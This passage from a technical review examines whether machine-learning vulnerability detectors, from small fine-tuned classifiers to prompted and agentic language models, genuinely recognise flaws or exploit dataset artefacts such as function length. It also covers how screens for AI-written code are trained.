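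The low F1 also does not prove that word counts are useless on DiverseVul. Only 5.4% of its functions are labelled vulnerable, and a classifier trained on such data tends to flag very few. A classifier that found 6% of the vulnerable functions, with 70% of its alarms correct, would also have an F1 of about 11%, but its alarms would be correct 13 times as often as random ones. The AUC would show whether this happened.

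CodeT5 may also rely on cues that depend on word order or on near copies in the training data. *DiverseVul* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, identifies poor generalisation to unknown projects as a major challenge. Detectors that had partly learned the coding habits of particular projects would generalise poorly in this way, but a project with unfamiliar libraries would be harder for any detector.

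More recent results agree with DiverseVul's. *VulValidate* (2026) reports on detectors trained on a merged version of BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, with corrected labels and without exact duplicates. CodeT5 found 39.7% of the vulnerable functions, and 44.7% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. Its F1 was 42%, whereas flagging every function would give about 6%. Even after this cleaning, a function's text contains information about its label, although some of this information could still come from project style or near copies.

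Risse and colleagues call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for good scores, but acknowledge that they did not prove that leading detectors rely on them. The evidence better fits the weaker statement. The conclusion holds for BigVul, mainly because of its wrong labels. Lu and Lagaisse add that LineVul trained on BigVul had an F1 of 0% on Juliet and 1.9% on Devign, so hardly anything it had learned was useful on other datasets. The evidence is suggestive for Devign, and the question is open for DiverseVul.

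### Flaws that are visible in one function

Some flaws depend little on the calling code. In the SARD example from the previous section, the function reserves 10 bytes and copies 40 into them, using only values it sets itself, so the copy overflows every time it runs. Code outside the function determines only whether an attacker can exploit the overflow.

Böhme, who co-wrote the original argument, later helped show how much a modern model can find in a single function. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list the assumptions a function's developer seems to have made, and to say whether each is reasonable and when it would fail. The output is a set of conditional explanations instead of a yes or no.

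Liu and Böhme tested this on 50 functions with vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. For 39 of them, at least one of the model's explanations matched the known cause. In 33 of those cases, the matching explanation disappeared when the model received the repaired version, so the flaw had probably triggered it. One function cancels a payment after checking that the payment belongs to the right website, but not that it belongs to the person cancelling it. Liu and Böhme regard flaws like this one, which rest on unreasonable assumptions, as independent of context. A caller could still check ownership first, but the function gives a reader good reason for suspicion.

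The model produced 310 findings for the 50 functions, or about eight for each known flaw it explained. Because this gave it several attempts at each function, Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for every function by hand. Of these, 37 described a real vulnerability and 13 were false alarms. In ten of the 13, the model correctly described how the code could fail, but a caller or a called function that it had not received already prevented the failure. The function's text was usually enough to find a weakness.

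Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, also found usable information in function text, but it was less reassuring. They trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of language models as they processed vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ functions. When the two versions had nearly the same length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable one higher in 78% of pairs, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. When the repair had removed code, it did so in only 55% of pairs, close to chance. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that repairs add. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of all pairs, so always choosing the shorter version as the vulnerable one would beat many detectors without any analysis of the code.

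### What partial information is good for

A probability can be useful even when a verdict would be unjustified. If the *VulValidate* figures held in practice, a security team that read only the flagged functions would find a flaw in nearly one in two, instead of one in 34. The team would then look up the callers itself. The team would still miss 60% of the vulnerable functions, which is acceptable when choosing what to read first but not when deciding what to release.

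The missing context also causes predictable errors in triage. *Needles at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses Windows functions for vulnerability researchers to examine, based on a list of each function's features. The model sometimes labelled a function as remotely attackable because it looked like a parser, even when the function was more than 40 calls deep and nothing in the features showed that its input came from a network. It substituted what is typical of parsers for the missing information about the input's source. An automatic gate that acts on the label would miss this error, which a researcher can catch by tracing the calls.

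Supplying more code only partly solves the problem. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, 2025) introduced 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs with their surrounding context. It reports 67% accuracy for leading models of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The F1 of over 70% on important weakness types is less impressive, because flagging every program in balanced pairs would score 66.7%. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that attaching callers, called functions and global variables can make detection worse, because most of the added code has little to do with the flaw. A reviewer therefore has to find the few facts that decide whether the code is vulnerable.

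A diff, the list of lines that a code change adds and removes, has the same limitation as a single function. It can cover several functions, but it usually omits the unchanged code that the change depends on. Suppose a developer adds a caller of `ResizeOutputTensors` that passes on a number read from a model file. The dangerous division is in a function that nobody edited, so it doesn't appear in the diff. If another developer deletes a caller's check for zero because it seems redundant, the diff looks like routine cleanup.

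A reviewer limited to such input can't certify a change as safe. A pass means at most that the visible lines contain no apparent flaw. An alarm is also conditional, and is more useful if it includes the condition. For `ResizeOutputTensors`, the reviewer could report that the function crashes when `num_splits` is zero. A person, or a reviewing model with access to the whole repository, could then check whether any caller allows that value.

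## Do large language models rely on the same shortcuts?

Most of the detectors in the experiments so far have about 125 million parameters and learned from the same datasets whose artefacts they exploit. Today's language models are many times larger and often classify code without any such training. How much they rely on the same shortcuts seems to depend on their training and on how much code they can read before answering.

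### A classifier that only counts

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, compared five fine-tuned models with a classifier whose only input is 23 code metrics, numbers describing a function's syntax. Five of the metrics count "code smells", such as `goto` statements and unexplained numeric constants. Twelve measure complexity, for example the number of loops, parameters and local variables. Three count memory operations such as pointer arithmetic, and three describe the size and shape of the syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from the code.

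To calculate a metric, the software selects the relevant parts of the syntax tree, gives each part a number, and takes the sum, average or maximum. For local variables, it gives each declaration a 1 and takes the sum. The result for `greet` is 1 both before and after the repair, so this metric can't be used to distinguish the two versions.

Weissberg and colleagues trained each model ten times on PrimeVul. They gave an automated search ten minutes to choose and combine standard classifiers for the metrics.

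| Detector | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7% |
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.3% |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.5% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 18.6% |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.5% |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | not public | 5.3% |

UniXcoder's lead over the classifier that uses all 23 metrics is well within the margin of error. A classifier that uses only the number of local variables still reaches over 90% of the 23-metric classifier's F1 and scores higher than StarCoder 2.

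GPT-4o scored about what it would get by flagging every function in PrimeVul. It had not been trained on PrimeVul's labels, so the other models' advantage probably comes mostly from that training. Counting reproduces the same advantage. This does not make size an artefact, because size may be a useful prior, like function length.

### Do the models count too?

Models can match the metrics' scores without using the same information, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for further evidence. They could recover most metrics from the models' internal representations with a linear formula. Giving the models the metrics as extra input changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average, and the models' predictions correlated with the metrics. These results are unsurprising, because any model that processes a whole function is likely to represent its size.

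The fourth step was a causal test. The researchers took earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history, so that the edits would look natural. For each edit they recorded the change in the model's prediction, Δy, and the changes in the 23 metrics. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts Δy from the metric changes. If Δs is the formula's prediction, the measure of dependence is

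R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − mean of Δy)².

An R² of 1 means the metric changes fully account for the shifts in prediction, and 0 means they account for none. R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, but close to 0 for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2.

The predictions of the three small models tend to change when a metric changes, but it is less certain that the metric causes the change. A commit that adds three variables also adds the code that uses them, and perhaps a new check or a new flaw, any of which could have changed the prediction. Adding unused variables to an otherwise unchanged function would have been a cleaner test. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden factor could inflate their figures, though they expect the linear formula to understate the real dependence.

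They suspect that the two 7-billion-parameter models use other simple features that the 23 metrics miss, since deeper analysis should have produced better scores. This is plausible because both models did worse than the metrics. But wrong labels and missing callers would also lower the score of a model that analysed the code properly. For models of this size, the study shows only that training on PrimeVul gave them no advantage over the metrics.

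### TrapEval: the same flaws with different safe examples

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested larger fine-tuned models with a framework called TrapEval. They merged C and C++ functions from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes into two datasets that share the same 24,747 vulnerable functions but have different sets of 19,418 safe ones. The safe functions are repaired versions of the vulnerable ones in the paired dataset and unrelated functions in the unpaired dataset.

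The five models have 6.7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset, once to give only a verdict and once to write out its reasoning first. The table shows the verdict-only results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is recall minus the false positive rate. This difference would be 0 for a model that flags functions regardless of their content.

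| Trained on | Tested on | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | Unpaired | 84.4% | 22.8% | 83.7% | 61.6 points |
| Unpaired | Paired | 97.5% | 94.4% | 72.7% | 3.1 points |
| Paired | Paired | 72.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% | 9.9 points |
| Paired | Unpaired | 77.1% | 74.9% | 65.9% | 2.2 points |

The model flags 94% of repaired functions (second row), only slightly lower than the share of vulnerable functions it flags (first row), so the first row alone makes it look more competent than it is. All five models behaved this way, with false positive rates of 94% to 95% on repaired code.

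An F1 of 72.7% hides this failure completely. Precision depends on recall r, the false positive rate f and the share p of functions that are vulnerable:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The reported precision of 57.96% implies that about 57.2% of the functions in this test are vulnerable. A program that flagged every function would therefore have an F1 of 2 × 0.572 / 1.572, or 72.8%, which is what the model scored.

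Ranking the training methods by F1 even puts them in the wrong order. The versions of Qwen3-8B trained on unpaired and paired data are both close to useless when each is tested on the other's dataset, with differences of 3.1 and 2.2 points, and the version trained on pairs does better on repaired code. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe models trained on unpaired data as noticeably better in the cross-dataset test, because their F1 is higher (72.7% against 65.9% for Qwen3-8B).

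The 94% figure probably overstates the problem, however. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so if both tests used the same ones, a model should find the same share in each. But all five models have a recall 12 to 17 points higher on the paired test. The tests must therefore contain different vulnerable functions, and any that are only in the paired test must have been in the unpaired training data. The models had already learned to flag many of these functions, and the repaired versions are close copies of them, so some of the false alarms may come from memorisation rather than a general shortcut.

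This problem does not affect the comparison between the first and third rows, where training and test data come from the same dataset. Qwen3-8B separates the classes by 62 points when the safe functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones, and by 10 when they are repaired versions of them. The other models show the same pattern, with F1 scores of 78% to 84% on unpaired data and 59% to 68% on pairs. Wrong labels contribute to the low paired scores, but most of what the models learn from unpaired data clearly does not help them recognise a repair.

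After training on pairs, Qwen3-8B had modest success on them, but this may be because it learned what repairs look like. It flagged 75% of unrelated functions as vulnerable, whereas a model that recognised flaws should clear those functions at least as readily as repaired ones.

### What written reasoning changed

To train the versions that output explanations, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write an example explanation for every training function. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct label, the weakness type and the developer's commit message, so it was justifying a known answer. The fine-tuned models then had to produce similar explanations from the code alone.

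Reasoning reduced false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on unpaired data, flagged 94% of repaired functions without reasoning and 65% with it. But this was mostly because it flagged fewer functions of any kind. Its recall on the same test fell from 97% to 69%, so the gap between recall and the false-alarm rate grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 points. Among the five models trained and tested on pairs, reasoning narrowed this gap for four, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell from 10 to 6 points.

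Seven kinds of harmless edit, including renaming, extra comments and code that never runs, lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points in the models without reasoning and by at most 1.1 points in those with it. The smaller drop is encouraging, but if a model barely separates the classes to begin with, its F1 has less room to fall.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether similarity between a vulnerable function and its repaired version affects the models' verdicts. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 50% on the most similar pairs to 63% on the least similar ones. The correlation was weak for every model, below 0.1 in absolute value, and the researchers point out that small changes are harder for anyone to spot. With reasoning, they found no significant correlation, but the models' lower recall could have hidden one.

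A separate language model, Qwen3.5-plus, sorted the mistaken explanations into eight types. Explanations for false alarms were often wrong about the order of execution or a library function. Explanations for missed flaws more often misapplied the definition of the weakness or failed to account for concurrency. The explanations may not reflect how the tested model reached its verdict.

The most informative comparison may be with Qwen3-8B before any fine-tuning, since it can reason without extra training. Its recall exceeded its false positive rate by 3 points on pairs and 7 points on unrelated functions. Fine-tuning with reasoning raised these gaps to 6 and 34 points. Nearly all the improvement came from separating vulnerable functions from unrelated ones, a task where dataset artefacts can help.

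### Repaired code that resembles vulnerable code

A model may raise false alarms on repaired code because it matches the code to vulnerable examples from training. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) tests this explanation using embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its input. Functions that the model treats as similar have embeddings close together.

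CodeBERT and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were fine-tuned on pairs of functions, one with a memory- or resource-safety flaw and the other with that flaw repaired, then tested on 845 new pairs. CodeBERT was 61% accurate and flagged 42% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has over 50 times as many parameters, was 63% accurate and flagged 39%.

The researchers measured whether CodeBERT's embedding of each repaired function was closer to vulnerable or to repaired training examples, then sorted the functions into ten equal groups by relative closeness. CodeBERT wrongly flagged 9.4% of the functions (about 8 of 85) in the group furthest from the vulnerable examples and 58.8% (about 50 of 85) in the closest group. The rate rose unevenly across the groups, and closeness only moderately predicted which functions CodeBERT would flag (AUC 0.64).

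The result fits the idea that resemblance to known vulnerable code causes false alarms, but the reasoning is partly circular. The same model produces both the embeddings and the predictions, and it was explicitly trained to place functions with the same label close together. A function that the model classifies as vulnerable will therefore tend to be near the vulnerable examples, whatever the reason for the classification. The study also reports this analysis only for CodeBERT, so it provides little evidence about large language models.

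CodeBERT classified both the vulnerable and the repaired version correctly in 39.5% of pairs that resembled its training data, but in only 18.9% of pairs from new projects. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that the model systematically misjudges repairs in new projects. However, its accuracy of 51.7% on those projects implies that it got both versions wrong in about 15.5% of pairs, slightly fewer than it got right. Its accuracy was close to chance, and it often gave both versions the same verdict.

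Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also did worse on unfamiliar code. Its accuracy fell from 68% on the test functions closest to the training data to 54% on the most distant. Its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78, so a team could not rely on it to catch the errors.

### Frontier models asked for a verdict

Unlike the models above, a prompted frontier model has not been fine-tuned on labelled vulnerability datasets, so a low score is much weaker evidence that it has learned a dataset's artefacts.

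Cichoń and Dmitruk also asked seven models whether individual C and C++ functions were vulnerable. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, but they had no tools and could not see the functions' callers. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 classified both the vulnerable and the patched version correctly in 9% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 8%, Grok 4.3 in 18% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B in 17%. The table breaks down the results for a larger set of 1,000 pairs.

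| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 because it flags nearly everything. Across seven models and six benchmarks, F1 correlated strongly (0.86) with how often a model flagged both the vulnerable and the fixed version of the same code, and hardly at all (0.16) with how often it classified both correctly.

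Qwen3-8B scored higher than Opus 4.8 on correct pairs alone, but it reversed more than half as many pairs as it got right. Opus 4.8 rarely classified the two versions differently. When it did, it correctly identified the vulnerable one about nine times in ten. It may have detected the flaw itself, or it may have relied on the extra check in a repaired function as a sign of safety.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also ran 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. For 37 of the 68 models they tested in total, correct pairs did not clearly outnumber reversed ones. Almost all the models gave both versions in a pair the same verdict more often than their overall flag rates would predict, so the verdicts depended largely on the text the two versions share. *MiST* (2026) reports similarly low results for fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which got between 3% and 18% of PrimeVul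 pairs right.

A model may give the same verdict on the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function for reasons other than a shortcut based on their shared text. When a function's safety depends on its callers, a reviewer who cannot read them has to guess, and will probably guess the same way for both versions. The repaired function may also have a second weakness, and a yes-or-no verdict does not identify the flaw it is based on.

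### Agents that read the repository

*VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, in addition to the code, a description of how control and data move through the function, matching entries from the CWE catalogue, and a summary of what the function does. With this material, GPT-4o got 147 of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs right (34%), compared with 40 when it reasoned step by step without it.

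In the same study, CodeBERT, a small model fine-tuned on PrimeVul's pairs, flagged all 870 test functions as vulnerable. It got no pairs right, yet its F1 of 66.7% was more than double that of GPT-4o's step-by-step answers.

Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, could not reproduce VulTriage's result with GPT-4o. With three open models from 2026, VulTriage got 14% to 26% of pairs right. They also ran VulAgent, which checks suspected vulnerabilities against the rest of the project, but it got only 13% to 20% right, so access to more code is evidently not enough. One of the models performed at chance when asked for a direct yes or no, even with repository context in its prompt, although a small classifier trained on its internal activations did better.

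*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result on these pairs. Its system uses two agents, neither of which runs any code. The first receives a function, can search the repository for callers and definitions, and lists statements that an attacker might exploit. The second investigates each statement and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. The system flags the function if the second agent confirms at least one statement.

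On 200 PrimeVul pairs, the system classified both the vulnerable function and its repaired version correctly in 42% of cases with Claude Opus 5.5, 30% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 26% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 24% with Qwen 3.8. It rarely got both wrong with any of the models. With Opus 5.5, it flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions, but also 54% of the repaired ones.

That second figure resembles the false alarms in TrapEval, but Pinzger and colleagues also checked what the alarms were about by having another language model compare each explanation with a description of the real flaw. Under a more lenient standard, a pair counts as correct if the system explained the real flaw in the vulnerable version and did not report it again in the repaired one. Opus 5.5 met this standard in 75.5% of pairs. It therefore repeated the old flaw in at most 24.5% of the repaired functions, so more than half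 of its alarms on repaired code must have concerned something else. The study does not establish how many of those other alarms were justified.

This is strong evidence that Opus 5.5 does not mainly react to a function's size or style, since those features alone could not lead it to explain the flaw and then drop the explanation after the repair. Some caution is needed because Opus 5.5 also drafted the reference list of exploitable statements, although two of the researchers checked it and changed the entries for only six functions. The model may also have seen some of the fixes in its training data, since about two thirds of the flaws date from 2021 and 2022.

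It is also unclear how much access to the repository helped. At its medium setting, Opus 5.5 made only about two searches per function when looking for candidates, yet it found an exploitable statement in 77% of the vulnerable functions. In Liu and Böhme's earlier work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also explained most of the flaws it was tested on from the function alone. The improvement over Opus 4.8 may be due as much to a better model, or to asking for specific statements instead of a verdict, as to the extra context.

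The table collects results on PrimeVul pairs. They come from different samples and prompts, so only large differences mean much.

| Model | Parameters | What it receives | Both right | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned on pairs | 125 million | one function | 0% | Tang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 8 billion | one function | 17% | Cichoń and Dmitruk |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | not public | one function | 9% | Cichoń and Dmitruk |
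| GPT-4o with VulTriage | not public | one function and notes about it | 34% | Tang and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.8, agent | 27 billion | function and repository | 24% | Pinzger and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agent | 552 billion | function and repository | 30% | Pinzger and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5, agent | not public | function and repository | 42% | Pinzger and colleagues |

### Agents that run code

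An agent that can run programs can test its predictions. If it predicts that a long name will overflow the buffer in `greet`, it can call the function with a long name and check whether the program crashes. A shortcut might influence where the agent looks, but whether the program crashes depends on the code.

Lbath and Amini note that agents have recently begun to find vulnerabilities in real software by using analysis tools, reading the surrounding code and testing their suspicions. Shortcuts alone are unlikely to explain a finding that an agent has confirmed in this way. But each verdict takes minutes, which Lbath and Amini consider far too slow to check every function as a coding agent writes it.

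Hunting for flaws also differs from screening code. An agent that hunts for flaws can discard any number of wrong guesses and still succeed by finding one real flaw, whereas a screen must classify every change. Running the code also protects against false alarms better than against missed flaws. An agent that must produce a crash before reporting a flaw will rarely report one that does not exist, but it may never test a function that looks routine.

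## What screens AI-written code and what each screen learns from

Coding agents now write code faster than people can review it. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This figure probably understates Claude's share, because it counts only the lines Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck.

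The share is harder to measure in public projects. *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) searched about 321,000 commits from 1,200 C and C++ repositories and found signs of AI authorship in 2.2% of them. This is a lower bound because it counts only commits in which the tool or the developer left a note. The search also goes back to 2022, when few developers used such tools, which lowers the overall share.

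The table groups the screens for AI-written code by what their verdicts are based on. The last column lists risks, some of which have not been shown to occur.

| Screen | Input | Training or tuning signal | Possible artefact or bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based analyser | source code | none; people write the rules | alarms about risky-looking calls that are used safely |
| Fine-tuned classifier | usually one function | labels from fixing commits or analysers | project style, length, the analysers' mistakes |
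| Prompted model | a function or diff, and instructions | general training and the prompt | a habit of answering yes or no |
| Probe | a model's activations | pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions | the typical look of a repair |
| Trained reviewing agent | a change, the repository and often test runs | inserted bugs, ratings, developers' reactions | a preference for flaws that are easy to insert, explain or fix |

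### Rules that people wrote

By default, GitHub runs CodeQL, a rule-based static analysis tool, on code from its own Copilot agent and from other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). If CodeQL finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the change. Copilot's agent also submits its code to a model for review (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026). The flaws that remain after these steps will tend to be ones the rules don't cover.

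Rule-based analysers are not trained on labelled code, so they cannot learn a dataset's artefacts, but a rule can still flag a vulnerable program for the wrong reason. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026), who founded the company behind a competing tool, tested analysers on 90 model-written programs in which a solver had found values that trigger a flaw. CodeQL flagged none of them, and Semgrep flagged two. Both had an overflow in a length calculation, but the Semgrep rule that fired only looks for calls to `strcat`, which happened to be in the same code. For overflows like these, the solver could choose any size, so checks elsewhere in a real program might prevent some of them.

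Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human judgement on 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o. Reviewers found that 39% of the samples contained the flaw their task was designed to provoke. Semgrep detected 54% of these flaws and CodeQL 34%. Their F1 scores were 53% and 45%, both lower than the 56% that flagging every sample would achieve. F1 again understates their performance, because the published precision implies false positive rates of about 32% and 11%. These are below the tools' detection rates, so both tools distinguish flawed samples from the rest to some extent.

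Semgrep missed nearly half the flaws, yet it called 60% of the samples secure, close to the true share of 61%. Similar totals can also hide differences between human and model-written code. In *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026), one analyser flagged similar shares of C++ programs written by people and by three open-weight models, but runtime checks caught errors 3.6 times as often in the models' programs.

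### Classifiers trained on labels

Fine-tuned classifiers were among the first learned screens tried on AI-written code. *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* (Chan, Kharkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector built at Microsoft that covers more than 250 vulnerability types and works on unfinished code as a developer types. On a set of high-risk programming tasks, the detector reduced vulnerabilities in model-written code by up to 90%.

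A classifier that screens AI-written code can learn any of the artefacts described earlier if its labels come from commits that fix vulnerabilities. The choice of safe examples also matters, as Huang and colleagues found when they trained the same models using either repaired functions or unrelated functions as the safe examples.

Training on AI-written code does not solve the problem if the labels come from rules. The LLMVul dataset contains 21,430 functions from commits credited to AI tools. Farhad and Dass labelled them using Semgrep, 54 text patterns, and Flawfinder, which looks for calls to functions it lists as risky. They labelled a function vulnerable if at least two of the three flagged it and safe if none did. They left out the 2,679 functions that only one flagged.

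This procedure lets a classifier predict the labels without analysing what the code does. If two of the three tools flagged a function, at least one of them was Flawfinder or the text patterns, and neither of those flagged any of the safe functions. A program that flags whatever Flawfinder or the text patterns flag would therefore match every label, except any that the researchers corrected by hand. A classifier could do nearly as well by learning a list of function names, and it would then miss whatever the tools miss.

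Farhad and Dass checked 100 functions by hand and reported a kappa of 0.79, which measures how well the two raters agreed, not how often the tools were right. All 100 functions came from the vulnerable class, so the check could not find flaws that the tools had missed.

The share of functions labelled vulnerable also varies by project. It is 3.4% in Serial Studio, which supplies 29% of the dataset's functions, and 20% in the repository of a programming language called Nature. Coding style could therefore again help a classifier predict the labels.

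### Verdicts from a prompted model

Prompted models vary widely in how readily they call code vulnerable, which depends on their general training and the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly everything in tests by Cichoń and Dmitruk, while several older code models in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) tended to call code secure.

Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of their flawed programs back to the models that had written them, and the models classified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. The test included no sound programs, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%, which was Mistral Large's score. The researchers conclude that models have knowledge of these flaws but do not apply it when writing code. They may be right, but the conclusion needs a false positive rate to support it.

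### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations instead of its answer. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces to represent each token of the code it reads. Most coding agents run on closed models whose activations customers cannot access, but a team can have an open-weight model read the agent's code and apply the probe to that model.

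Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested this idea with five open-weight models. Wiryadi combined the activations from one layer into a single list h for each function, from which the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for vulnerable functions and low for repaired ones. The training data consisted of pairs of Python functions with four types of weakness: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

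The main test used 147 real Python vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function. Depending on the model, the probe scored the vulnerable version higher than its repair in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wiryadi prompted the same models for a written verdict, the verdict was the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases.

The written verdicts were right for both versions in only 1% to 13% of pairs. These figures are not directly comparable with the probe's result, because guessing ranks half the pairs correctly but gets both verdicts right in at most a quarter of them. The probability that a model assigns to the word "yes" allows a fairer comparison, since it can also be used to rank the two versions.

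| Model | Probe ranks the pair correctly | Probability of "yes" ranks it correctly (best prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 56.2% |

The probe did better with all five models, but its lead over prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant for only one. Much of the difference between the probe and written verdicts therefore comes from reducing a probability to a single word.

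Like other detectors trained on pairs, the probe may have learned what repairs look like. Cichoń and Dmitruk's similar classifier apparently had. Wiryadi compares the probe only with prompting, not with a simple rule such as choosing the shorter function. For four of the five models, h contains each activation's highest value across the function's tokens. A maximum over more tokens tends to be larger, so the probe may be able to detect a function's length easily.

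The probe's success on new types of weakness shows that it learned more than the four types it was trained on. It could still be relying on this shortcut, though, because repairs for many types of flaw add a check. The earlier probes in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* could also have fit coincidences in their training data, since they had only about 50 to 150 examples per vulnerability type.

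A working screen would receive a function without its repaired version, so it would need a threshold for raising an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classified 72% to 77% of functions correctly on held-out code with the four weaknesses it was trained on. For other types of weakness, Wiryadi tested only the ranking. In early runs on C and C++, the probe did no better than chance, possibly because of the language, the types of weakness or the small sample. Wiryadi has not yet tested the probe on code written by agents.

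### Training on bugs inserted on purpose

Reviewing agents write comments, so their developers need a way to tell good comments from bad ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for CriticGPT, a model built to find errors in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe the bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the edited code, including their own description. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT further to write critiques that this model scored highly.

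Inserting bugs makes the rankings more reliable, because the contractors know of at least one real error that a good critique should mention. Juliet's labels are certain because its bugs were also inserted deliberately, but here the surrounding code came from a language model instead of a template.

The inserted bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's natural errors and harder for people to find. This was partly intentional, because contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. The comparison also included only natural errors that a person had already caught, which made them easier than average to find.

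These differences affected what CriticGPT learned. McAleese and colleagues found that the version trained only with reinforcement learning left out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The model had learned which errors to report from the way the bugs were collected, so this failure did not require a surface cue such as indentation. CriticGPT did also learn to find bugs, since contractors preferred its critiques of natural errors to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

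Editing could also leave traces in the code. The edited answers in the training data averaged 396 tokens and the unedited ones 313, so length gave some indication of which answers contained an inserted bug. To look for such traces, the researchers trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models performed poorly, which suggests that length and other simple cues were of little help, but larger models did better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they must have been using information that the classifier did not.

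### OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT worked on short answers and could not open other files. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described a reviewer that can search a whole repository and run code. OpenAI trained it as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It examines pull requests, which are sets of changes that someone proposes to merge. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 of them a day for outside users, as well as every one at OpenAI. (A separate OpenAI system, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe, screens an agent's actions instead of its code.)

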